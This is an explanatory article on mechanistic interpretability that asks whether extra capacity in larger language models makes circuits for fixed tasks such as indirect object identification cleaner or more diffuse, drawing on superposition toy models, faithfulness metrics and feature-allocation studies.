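# Whether extra capacity in larger models makes circuits for fixed tasks cleaner or more diffuse

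## What a circuit is and how its cleanness is measured

A language model is a neural network that takes text and scores every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal computations produce the scores. One of the main things they study is the circuit, a small subgraph of a model's components and connections that is enough to perform one task, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

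Large models do many tasks that small models already do well. For these tasks, a large model has more neurons, dimensions and attention heads than it needs. The extra capacity could make a task's mechanism cleaner, with each part doing one job, or it could let the task spread over more parts that partly repeat one another and partly serve other tasks.

### Width, heads, neurons and edges

For each token in the text, a transformer passes a vector from layer to layer, and every layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The model's width is the number of coordinates in the vector, which ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

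Two kinds of component, attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), read from the stream and add their output back to it. Attention heads move information between tokens, so a head at the end of a sentence can retrieve information about an earlier word. The heads in a layer run independently and in parallel, and each works with a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions. An MLP handles one token at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates and applies a simple non-linear function. An MLP typically has four neurons for every dimension of the stream. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer model, the earlier layers hold about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

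Since the stream is a sum, a component in layer 10 can read what a component in layer 2 wrote there, whatever the layers between them do. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph whose nodes are usually heads and whole MLPs, with an edge from each component to every later one that could read its output. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

A model's width has no effect on the number of edges in its graph. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes that share their training data. The versions with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters both have 24 layers of 16 heads. The larger version is 2,048 dimensions wide and the smaller 1,024, but both graphs have 80,581 edges. Anything the wider model does with its extra dimensions happens inside the nodes, so counting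 edges cannot detect it.

### Features and the two expectations

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes what goes on inside the nodes in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, usually as a direction in its activations (the numbers that its components output). If feature 1 has direction W₁ and is present with strength x₁, feature 2 has direction W₂ and strength x₂, and so on, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … A later component can read a feature off by taking the dot product of this vector with the feature's direction.

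A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. It has room for exponentially many that are almost at right angles, and a network can use these to represent more features than it has dimensions. That is superposition, and its price is interference. Suppose two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.1. When the first feature is present at strength 1 and the second is absent, a reading of the second gives 0.1 instead of 0. The network can live with this error if the features are rare, because then few of them occur together. (Feature capacity, the share of one dimension that a feature has to itself, puts a number on the crowding.)

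Superposition would also explain why single neurons are often hard to interpret. A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. When a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to be polysemantic.

On this picture, larger models should have cleaner circuits. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a trained network is in some sense a noisy simulation of a larger, sparser one, and one of their working definitions of a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. With more capacity for a fixed task, its features should no longer have to share neurons. Many researchers expect the opposite, that larger models develop more redundancy and distribute a computation over more components, and so withstand the removal of any one of them. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh,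 2026) describes this as the field's standard assumption and disputes it.

### Indirect object identification

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store ..." with "Mary". It became interpretability researchers' standard test case after *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced a circuit for it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

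Their main measure is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token, and the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a positive value means that "Mary" is the more likely continuation. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, or odds of about 35 to 1, and it ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of them.

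The circuit has 26 heads of seven types. Its method is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. In the example sentence the types do the following (a head "attends to" the token from which it takes information):

- Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is a repeat.
- Previous token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it.
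- Induction heads attend from the second "John" to that token, which gives a further signal of the repeat.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) bring the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name mover heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
- Negative name mover heads lower the score of the name to which they attend.
- Backup name mover heads do the copying if the regular name movers are out of action.

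### Ablation and faithfulness

Claims of this kind rest on ablation, which means disabling a component to see what depends on it. The crudest method is to set the component's activation to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the activation's usual value, so Wang and colleagues replaced the activation with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name a head carries while preserving the information that it carries a name.

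A third method swaps in activations from a corrupted prompt, which differs from the original as little as possible but has a different answer. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) use the corrupted prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John". To test a proposed circuit, they feed in the original prompt and give every edge outside the circuit its activation from the corrupted one. If "Mary" still scores higher than "John", the circuit carries the information that determines the answer.

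Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour under such a test. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with everything ablated. A score of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 that it matches the full model. Wang and colleagues used a simpler ratio. Their circuit reached a logit difference of 3.10 against the full model's 3.56, or 87%. With mirror-image corrupted prompts, though, a fully ablated model should score about −3.56, and a circuit at 3.10 would then have a faithfulness of 6.66/7.12, or 94%.

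The ablation method affects faithfulness scores even more than the formula does. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the IOI circuit by ablating edges instead of nodes, using swapped activations instead of averages, and ablating all token positions instead of selected ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below zero. Faithfulness scores for a small and a large model are therefore comparable only if both were measured in the same way.

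Researchers now automate most of the search for circuits. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm that starts at the model's output and works backwards, ablating one edge at a time. It permanently removes an edge if ablating it changes the output by less than a set threshold. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model has to supply a later year, the algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small.

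The algorithm finds one circuit, but other circuits may perform the task just as well. Makou and colleagues ran it three times on fresh samples of the same copying task in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. Only 21 to 27% of the edges appeared in all three runs, although the circuits performed equally well. Moving the threshold one step up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two to three.

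### Five ways to be clean

"Clean" covers at least five different measurements, and they need not move together.

The simplest measure of cleanness is the number of components or edges in a circuit that reaches a set level of faithfulness. This number matters to anyone who wants to check the circuit by hand. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, notes that a circuit of 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, few enough to test one by one, while a circuit of 400 edges has 2⁴⁰⁰.

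Another measure is the fraction of the model's edges that belong to the circuit, which Tigges and colleagues report is often less than 5%. In an invented example, a small model has 400 edges and uses 20 of them for a task, while a large model has 6,000 and uses 60. The large model's circuit has three times as many edges, and its subsets number about 10¹⁸ rather than about a million, too many to check exhaustively. But it takes up only 1% of the large model, compared with 5% of the small one. Circuits in the Pythia models behave in roughly this way.

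A falling percentage of edges is weak evidence on its own that a circuit is cleaner, because the number of possible edges grows faster than the number of components. Joining every pair among 29 components gives about 400 edges, and joining every pair among 110 gives about 6,000. The components increase almost fourfold and the edges about fifteenfold, so any circuit that grows less than fifteenfold will contain a smaller percentage of the edges.

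Fractions also depend on how one draws the graph. Senthil Kumar counts 2,041 edges in GPT-2 small, while Conmy and colleagues count about 32,000. All the heads in a layer share one input in the smaller graph, while each head in the larger graph has three inputs of its own, two that determine where it attends and one that determines what it copies. This multiplies the edges into the attention layers by 36. The fraction of nodes in a circuit likewise depends on what one counts as a node. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit are 18% of the model's 144 heads, but the circuit's share falls to 1.1% if one counts each head separately at each token position, as Wang and colleagues do.

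Concentration is how much of the task's performance depends on the few most important components. Venkatesh measures it by how much performance drops after ablating the most important head, and by how many heads one must ablate, in order of importance, to destroy 80% of performance. The invented 60-edge circuit could be more concentrated than the 20-edge circuit if two of its edges accounted for nearly all of its performance and the 20 edges contributed equally.

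Redundancy makes ablation results harder to interpret. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. Little damage from an ablation can mean that many components contribute to the task, or that a few perform it and others replace them when they are removed.

A small, concentrated circuit can also have components that each do several unrelated things. Selectivity is the extent to which each component responds to only one feature, so a circuit of monosemantic neurons would score high. Selectivity is harder to determine for attention heads. Given a name, the name mover heads place it among their five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. This result covers only how they handle names, and Tigges and colleagues point out that nobody has yet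 characterised what these heads do across the whole range of text.

The last measurement is overlap with other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measures it in two ways. The first is the Jaccard index, which is the number of components two circuits share divided by the number in either, so two circuits of 20 components with 10 in common score 10/30, or 0.33. The second is to ablate one task's circuit and measure how much performance on another task drops. The results depend heavily on whether the units are whole heads and MLPs or single neurons, so a comparison between model sizes has to use the same unit throughout.

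A comparison of circuit overlap across model sizes should also allow for chance. Two random sets of 20 edges out of 400 share one edge on average, and two random sets of 60 out of 6,000 share 0.6. The Jaccard index would therefore drop from about 0.026 to 0.005 without any change in how specialised the circuits are.

### Why the small model must already do the task well

None of these measurements can isolate the effect of capacity if the larger model is also better at the task. A component found only in the larger model might be there because the model had room for it, or because the task needs it and the small model lacks it. In an extreme case from Mueller and colleagues, Meta's Llama-3.1 8B answers 96% of two-digit addition problems correctly and GPT-2 small answers none. Any addition circuit found in GPT-2 small would therefore be one that produces wrong answers. A usable fixed task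 is the same across models and simple enough that small and large models both do it well. IOI meets this standard, since even GPT-2 small scores 92% on it.

The smallest models can fail the condition even on simple tasks. Tigges and colleagues left the 70-million-parameter Pythia out of their analysis of the IOI mechanism because it never learns the task. On the copying task of Makou and colleagues, the same model is right 30 to 67% of the time, depending on how common the words are, while the four larger models all reach at least 92.9%. Makou and colleagues conclude that baseline performance is probably the main reason their measurements vary with model size. In support, they cite the Pythia models with 160 million and 1 billion parameters, which both do the task well, have graphs of similar size, and behave alike.

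Venkatesh counts a model as able to do IOI if its average logit difference is positive. The 160-million-parameter Pythia meets this threshold with a difference of 0.29, which corresponds to odds of only about 1.3 to 1 for the right name. On a second task, continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens, the same model does worse than chance, and ablating 20 heads doesn't meaningfully reduce its performance. Venkatesh therefore lists the number of heads needed to destroy 80% of its performance as "more than 20". The model has no measurable circuit for this task, but that figure could be misread as evidence of a very diffuse one.

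## The argument that more dimensions give each feature a cleaner representation

The theoretical case for cleaner circuits in larger models comes from toy models, which are networks so small that researchers can choose every feature. Researchers can see directly from a toy model's weights how many features share a dimension. They can't count this in a language model because nobody has a complete list of its features.

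### Compressing features and recovering them

Elhage and colleagues designed the standard example for *Toy Models of Superposition*. Its input x is a list of N numbers, one for the strength of each feature. Each feature is absent (strength 0) with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the N numbers into a vector h with only D coordinates and then tries to recover them:

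h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of the matrix W are the feature directions Wᵢ, so multiplying h by Wᵀ gives one reading per feature. The network then adds a constant from the vector b to each reading and applies the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training minimises the squared difference between x′ and x, with each feature's error weighted by its importance, because some features help a real network's predictions more than others.

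Without the ReLU, the network does best by giving each of the D most important features its own dimension and dropping the rest, because any further feature would interfere with those already there. The ReLU makes sharing dimensions worthwhile by removing negative interference. Suppose two features share a single dimension, with directions 1 and −1, and only the first is present, at strength 0.8. Then h is 0.8, the readings are 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0, so both outputs are correct. The network makes a mistake only when both features are present at once.

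Sharing a dimension works well for rare features. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected squared error for two features that are either on or off. If each is on with probability p, sharing the dimension gives an error of 2p², while keeping one feature and dropping the other gives p. At p = 0.05, these errors are 0.005 and 0.05, and sharing gives the lower error for any p below one half.

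Elhage and colleagues saw the same shift when they trained networks to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and left out the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. They also varied the sparsity and relative importance of two features in a network with one dimension, and found sharp boundaries between a feature having its own dimension, sharing one, and not being represented.

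### How a network divides its dimensions

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i, its share of a dimension, as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including feature i itself. If Wᵢ is at right angles to every other direction, only its own term is left and Cᵢ is 1. In an opposed pair of length 1, the partner adds a term of (−1)² = 1, so each feature has a capacity of 1/2. In a regular pentagon, the squared dot products with the other four directions add up to 1.5, so each feature has a capacity of 1/2.5, or 0.4. The five capacities add up to 2, the highest total possible in two dimensions, because capacities never add up to more than the number of dimensions, D.

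Scherlis and colleagues note that a feature's capacity, Cᵢ, is also the squared correlation between the feature's true strength and its reading before the ReLU. At a capacity of 0.25, the feature accounts for a quarter of the variation in its reading, and interference accounts for the rest.

Training then amounts to dividing a total capacity of D among N features. The marginal value of capacity is the drop in loss from giving a feature slightly more of it. If one feature in a shared dimension has a higher marginal value than another, moving a little capacity to it lowers the loss, so at the optimum all the features that share have the same marginal value. This value is the threshold for the other features. An important feature's marginal value may still be above the threshold when it has a whole dimension, but it gets no more capacity because it can't use more than one dimension. A minor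 feature whose marginal value is below the threshold even at zero capacity gets none. The rule assumes only that extra capacity never hurts and that every possible division of capacity can be produced by some set of weights.

Sharing also requires diminishing returns. If each bit of capacity made the next more valuable, the best plan would be to give some features everything and the others nothing. To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues analysed a network that has to compute a weighted sum of the squares of its features, with fewer neurons than features. Its expected loss is

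(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where vᵢ is the importance of feature i and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first term penalises representing a feature at the wrong strength, and the second penalises interference. The balance between them depends on k, the kurtosis of the features, which measures how much of their variation comes from rare, large values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A feature that is absent 99% of the time, and otherwise takes a value spread evenly around zero, has a kurtosis of 180, and interference then matters little compared with getting the strengths right.

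At a kurtosis of 3 or less, a network with D dimensions gives one each to the D most important features and none to the rest. At a kurtosis k above 3, features share dimensions if their importance lies between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ, where λ is a cut-off that falls as the network gets wider. At a kurtosis of 180, the upper end of this range is about 90 times the lower end, so features of very unequal importance can share dimensions.

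### One important feature among a thousand

Suppose there are N = 1,000 features. One has importance V = 5, and the other 999 have importance 1. In the limit of very high kurtosis, features that share get capacity in proportion to their importance. The importances add up to N − 1 + V = 1,004, so the important feature gets

C ≈ D·V / (N − 1 + V)

up to a maximum of 1. The others divide what is left.

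| Dimensions (D) | Capacity of the important feature | Capacity of each other feature |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The unrounded value at 200 dimensions is 0.996, and the important feature has a whole dimension once there are 201. Every dimension added after that goes to the other 999 features. The limit is a fair approximation for sparse features. At a kurtosis of 180, the full formula gives the important feature 0.29 of a dimension when there are 50 dimensions, 0.54 when there are 100, and a whole dimension when there are 192 or more.

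So if a fixed task depends on a few important features, their directions should stop overlapping with those of other features long before the model has a dimension for every feature. The unimportant features also benefit from added dimensions. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on the total interference among N directions of length 1 in D dimensions. The squared dot products, with each pair counted in both orders, add up to at least N(N − D)/D. For 1,000 features, the minimum is 19,000 at 50 dimensions, 9,000 at 100, 4,000 at 200 and zero at 1,000.

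The important feature's capacity rises smoothly to a whole dimension partly because of the model Scherlis and colleagues chose. When they ran the recovery network of Elhage and colleagues with six features in three dimensions, a feature could keep sharing a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. Over a wide range of importance, its capacity stayed near 1/2, the value for two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension. With six features in five dimensions, a sufficiently important feature did get its own dimension.

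A feature may also benefit very little from going from half a dimension to a whole one. Capacity describes readings before the ReLU, and the ReLU can remove most of the interference. Shi and colleagues show that for two on-or-off features in one dimension, each on with probability p, a linear readout explains at most half of each feature's variance, while a readout with a ReLU explains 1 − p/(1 − p). If each feature is on 1% of the time, the ReLU readout explains about 99%, so a dimension of its own would add only about 1%. The gain could easily be this small for features behind a task that a small model already does well. Under the allocation rule, extra dimensions would then go to the features that still reduce the loss most, which may belong to other tasks.

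### From dimensions to neurons

A feature with a capacity of 1 can still share neurons with other features. If two features each align with a different neuron and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron then responds to both features, but the directions stay at right angles and no information is lost. Nothing in the residual stream favours one rotation over another, but an MLP applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which favours feature directions that align with neurons.

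Elhage and colleagues found that features lined up with individual neurons when there were enough neurons. They trained a network with six hidden ReLU neurons to output the absolute values of three features. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each feature needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, and the trained network assigned them this way. With 100 features and 40 neurons, the result depended on how often features occurred. When features were common, each neuron represented a single feature. When they were very rare, every neuron was highly polysemantic. At intermediate levels, some neurons still represented a single feature, and these tended to be the most important features.

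Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, varied the number of neurons in a network from 16 to more than 512 while keeping the features the same. They used 512 features, each present in one input out of 64, so an average input contained eight. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 dimensions, and the network had to recover all 512 through a single layer of neurons. They then presented the features one at a time and counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature produced more than 99.9% of its total response.

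The number of monosemantic neurons rose with layer size, even after there were more neurons than features and the loss had stopped falling. But the fraction of neurons that were monosemantic peaked at about one neuron per feature and declined in larger layers. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that limited training time partly explains the decline, since the largest networks were still gaining monosemantic neurons after their loss had stopped improving.

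The count and the fraction answer different questions. Someone tracing a fixed task wants its features to have neurons of their own, and the rising count makes that more likely. Someone who picks a neuron at random is interested in the fraction, which can fall simply because the features have run out. In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. Those 513 neurons are about half the layer. (The second neurons were not spares. Two ReLUs can fit a more accurate curve to a feature's strength than one can.)

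Some neurons remained polysemantic even in the cleanest networks. There were 33 when features were compressed into 32 dimensions, 65 with 64 dimensions, and 130 with 128. Together they add a small amount to every output in proportion to the feature's apparent strength. Their number rises with the width of the input rather than the total number of neurons. Larger transformers usually have both wider inputs and more neurons, so they might gain polysemantic neurons of this kind along with clean ones. The experiment that varied the number of neurons kept the input at 64 dimensions, so it did not test the effect of extra width.

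### What training finds when there is room

The allocation rule describes the best possible solution, but training may not find a clean one. Jermyn and colleagues trained several networks with 1,024 neurons on the same 512 features, changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights. The networks reached practically the same loss, but those trained at high learning rates had a clean neuron for nearly every feature, while those trained at low rates had many neurons that responded to a large fraction of the features.

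The starting biases also mattered. Clean neurons had moderately negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive until its input is strong and so filter out weak interference. When Jermyn and colleagues started all the biases near −1, the networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate. These networks did slightly better than those with ordinary starting biases when they had more neurons than features, but slightly worse with 256 to 512 neurons. Jermyn and colleagues take this as tentative support for the view that polysemanticity is a response to having too few neurons. How strongly training favours clean solutions depends on the task, since the more monosemantic networks had clearly lower loss when the task was changed to computing absolute values.

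How cleanly a network represents each feature also depends on the loss function used in training. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which two networks, each with 50 neurons, had to apply a ReLU to each of the same 100 features. The network trained on squared error handled half of the features and ignored the rest. The network trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily, handled all 100, using five to seven neurons for each feature and each neuron for ten to twelve features.

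Features can even share neurons by accident, which Lecomte and colleagues (2024) call incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. Because the initial weights are random, each feature starts out slightly more correlated with one neuron than with any other. Training strengthens that link, and if there is also some pressure to keep few neurons active, that neuron ends up representing the feature by itself. When two features start out most correlated with the same neuron, both can end up there even though other neurons are unused.

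The preliminary report on this work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, estimates how often it happens. With M neurons, the chance that two given features start with the same leading neuron is 1/M. There are about N²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of collisions is about N²/(2M). In half of these, the two features have the same sign and interfere, which forces at least one of them off the neuron. In the other half, they have opposite signs, like the opposed pairs above, so the output ReLU removes the interference and both features stay. This results in about N²/(4M) polysemantic neurons.

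Experiments with 256 features and 256 to 4,096 neurons roughly matched the formula, which gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256, 16 in a layer of 1,024 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Since each holds two features, the chance that a particular feature shares its neuron falls from about 50% to 12.5% and then to 3%. Doubling the number of neurons only halves the number of polysemantic ones, and a layer is unlikely to have none until its neuron count approaches the square of the number of features, or about 65,000 neurons for 256 features.

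The case with 256 neurons is also a direct counterexample to the inference that more room makes representations cleaner. It has exactly one neuron available for each feature. If 64 neurons hold two features each, the other 128 features occupy 128 neurons, and the remaining 64 neurons do nothing. The capacities then add up to 192 out of a possible 256. Scherlis and colleagues' account assumes that a network uses all its capacity, but training left a quarter of it unused.

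But this toy model is quite artificial. Its hidden neurons have no activation function, so one neuron can output +1 for one feature and −1 for another, which an ordinary ReLU neuron can't do. The pressure towards few active neurons comes from an explicit penalty on activations, which the report acknowledges is uncommon in practice, although Lecomte and colleagues later found that noise in the neurons can have the same effect. And the training data never contained two features at once. A reader of the preliminary report objected that sharing neurons would increase the loss if features sometimes appeared together, and predicted that polysemanticity would then drop sharply, perhaps to zero. The reply was that most unrelated features very rarely appear together in real data. The report doesn't test how often features would need to appear together for the effect to disappear, but it does show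 that a model with spare neurons can still have neurons that represent several features.

### A fixed number of features

Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, has suggested that in some cases larger models "may store less features in superposition". He was commenting on the forum post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, and discussing why InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, seemed easier to interpret than the older AlexNet, which in turn seemed easier than very small networks. He also listed other possible explanations, including overfitting and the peculiarities of vision models, and described the underlying observations as neither rigorous nor systematic. He expected language models to behave quite differently, because their features are typically much sparser. In an exchange quoted in the post, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda said that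 one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, the reverse of the pattern for images.

*Toy Models of Superposition* itself leaves open whether superposition will disappear with enough scale, stay at a constant fraction of the features represented, or increase. The sharp boundaries that Elhage and colleagues found give some grounds for optimism, since they suggest that a network could leave superposition completely instead of only reducing it.

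The argument depends on whether N stays the same while D grows. In the example with 1,000 features, the important one reached a whole dimension because no new features competed for the added space. If the number of ordinary features had doubled along with the dimensions, its capacity at D = 100 would have been about 0.25, the same as at D = 50. Similarly, when features greatly outnumber dimensions in Elhage and colleagues' model, doubling D doubles the number of features it learns.

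Part of the argument still holds. According to Shi and colleagues, the squared dot product of two directions scattered evenly in D dimensions averages 1/D, however many directions there are. The typical dot product would fall from 0.031 in the Pythia model with a width of 1,024 to 0.022 in the one with a width of 2,048. If about the same number of features is present at once in both models, each reading should be slightly less noisy in the wider model, even if that model represents many more features overall.

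## How larger models use extra dimensions for additional features

The main objection to the case for cleaner circuits is that a larger model may learn more features instead of giving the old ones more room. In the example with one feature of importance V = 5 among ordinary features of importance 1, the formula C ≈ D·V / (N − 1 + V) gives these capacities as the number of features grows and the number of dimensions stays at D = 200:

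| Number of features (N) | Capacity of the important feature | Capacity of each other feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 4,000 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

One feature is five times as important as the rest, so it keeps a whole dimension until there are about five features per dimension.

The table gives the new features the same importance as the old ones. If the 3,000 features that separate the first row from the last each had an importance of 0.1 instead of 1, they would raise the total importance from 1,004 to 1,304, and C would be 1,000/1,304, or 0.77, instead of 0.25. So the strength of the objection depends on how important the larger model's added features are, as well as on how many it adds.

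### New features first, then more room

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, varied the width of Elhage and colleagues' recovery network. They gave it 10,000 equally important features, with about 50 present in each input. Narrow networks represented some features about equally well and dropped the rest, although nothing distinguished one feature from another. At first, extra width mostly let the network represent more features, and the loss fell slowly. Past a critical width, the network represented all 10,000, so extra width could only reduce interference, and the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the width. At every width they tested, the network represented more features than it had dimensions.

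Dropping a feature adds the same loss at any width. Representing it adds loss through interference, which grows with the number of features present at once and shrinks with width. The two losses are equal at a critical width roughly proportional to E·log(N/E), where N is the total number of features and E is the average number present at once. Starting from 10,000 features with 50 present, doubling the total raises the critical width by only 13%, while doubling the number present raises it by 74%. Very rare features, even many of them, therefore do little to raise the width at which extra dimensions start to reduce interference.

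When some features were more common than others, the network tended to drop the rarest. The common ones also took up more dimensions and had less interference. A task that small models already do well probably relies on fairly common features, which would be among the first to get directions and extra dimensions. But this network has a fixed list of features, so it runs out of new ones to represent. Language may have so many rare features that a real model never runs out.

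### Which features a larger model adds

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, worked out which features a network learns next as it gets wider. They trained networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, each requiring the network to predict certain numbers from a list of 1,024 inputs. Some tasks were common and others rare, and each depended on its own features, some strong and some weak. All the tasks shared one layer, whose width limited how many features the network could keep.

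Huang and colleagues proved that the best layer of width D keeps the D features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency times the feature's strength. Suppose task A makes up 95% of the data and task B makes up 5%, and in both tasks the strongest feature has strength 1, the next 1/4, the next 1/9 and so on. Task A's features then have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, while task B's start at 0.05. The best layer of width 4 keeps four features from task A and none from task B. A fifth dimension adds task B's strongest feature, because its utility of 0.05 is higher than the 0.038 of task A's fifth feature.

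Five is therefore task B's critical width, the smallest width at which its best feature is worth more than the weakest feature the common task would otherwise keep. Huang and colleagues tested this most directly with 32 tasks that needed one feature each. The theory predicts that each task's critical width equals its frequency rank, so the tenth most common task needs a width of 10. Networks with widths from 1 to 64 matched the prediction, apart from small discrepancies because the researchers did not test every width.

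The order in which the network learns features depends on task complexity as well as frequency, because a complex task spreads its signal over many features. In one variant, the rarest task needed 12 features to cover 90% of its signal, while the most common needed two. Some of the rarest task's features had higher utility than the minor features of more common tasks, and the network learned them first.

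At a width of 16, the layer in the invented example keeps 13 features of task A and three of task B. Nine of the 12 added dimensions go to task A, which the network could already do, and the share of task A's signal that the layer misses falls from 13% to under 5%.

Extra width also changes training. Each batch of data produces a gradient, which determines how to change the weights to lower the loss. Huang and colleagues proved that the size of the gradient from common tasks is limited by how much of those tasks the layer still has to learn. If the unlearned part falls to a quarter, the upper limit halves. A narrow layer never finishes learning the common tasks, so their updates keep overwriting whatever it has learned about rare ones.

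In the simplest case, two tasks compete for one neuron. After a rare example, each update from the common task removes a fixed share of what the neuron has just learned. With a step size of 0.01, about 13% remains after 100 updates. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in the full set-up when they withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch. Narrow networks learned something from each batch and lost it before the next, while wide ones kept enough to build on.

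These results support the objection, since a larger model does use width for features that a smaller one lacks. But they also support the case for cleaner circuits, because the new features rank below all those the smaller model kept and so cannot displace the features of a common fixed task. The larger model learns that task more fully, and the task's weakest features no longer compete with rare tasks for the last few dimensions.

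The experiment cannot show whether the new features crowd the old ones, because its shared layer is linear and gains nothing from superposition. A model that learns a task more fully may also have a larger circuit for it, since there are 13 features to trace instead of four.

A larger model could also replace one feature of a fixed task with several. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the example of a feature for text in capital letters. Instead of one general neuron, a larger model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online posts. Each neuron would be more specific, but a circuit that depends on one feature in the smaller model would depend on three in the larger one.

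### Rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained five language models based on OLMo, an open design from the Allen Institute for AI, on up to 210 billion tokens. The models had from 4 million to 4 billion parameters and widths from 64 to 4,096. The researchers mixed two made-up tasks into the training text at controlled frequencies, from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Both tasks used 100 ordinary tokens to stand for the numbers from 0 to 99. In one task, the model was given two of these tokens and had to predict a token that indicated whether the first number was smaller. In the other, it had to predict the token for their sum, minus 100 if the sum reached 100.

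Larger models learned the tasks from less frequent examples than smaller ones did, and they also correctly handled pairs that were not in the training data. At the same overall frequency, models did worse on the comparison task when its examples came in large batches with long gaps between them.

Huang and colleagues looked for the features the models had learned for each task. For comparisons, the largest effect came from a single direction in the first layer's residual stream that ordered the 100 tokens. When they swapped the value along this direction between two prompts, the answer changed as expected 96% of the time. For addition, they looked for Fourier modes, wave-like patterns over the numbers from 0 to 99 that networks use for this kind of arithmetic. Larger models represented the order of the tokens more accurately and had more Fourier modes.

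The count of Fourier modes is hard to interpret as evidence of how clean a circuit is, because it is summed over all layers. A pattern that appears in ten layers counts ten times, so a higher total could mean either a richer mechanism or a more repetitive one. If a small model never learned the task, comparing it with a larger model also doesn't hold the task fixed.

The gradient measurements bear more directly on interference. For the neurons most involved in comparisons, Huang and colleagues calculated the direction in which the task's examples would change the weights. They measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the gradient from ordinary text. A similarity of 0 means the two are at right angles. The similarity averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with a spread of 0.09, and less than 0.0001 in the 1-billion-parameter model, with a spread of 0.02. The overlap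 in the small model seemed to be mostly accidental. Gradients in a wider model have more coordinates, so accidental overlaps should be smaller.

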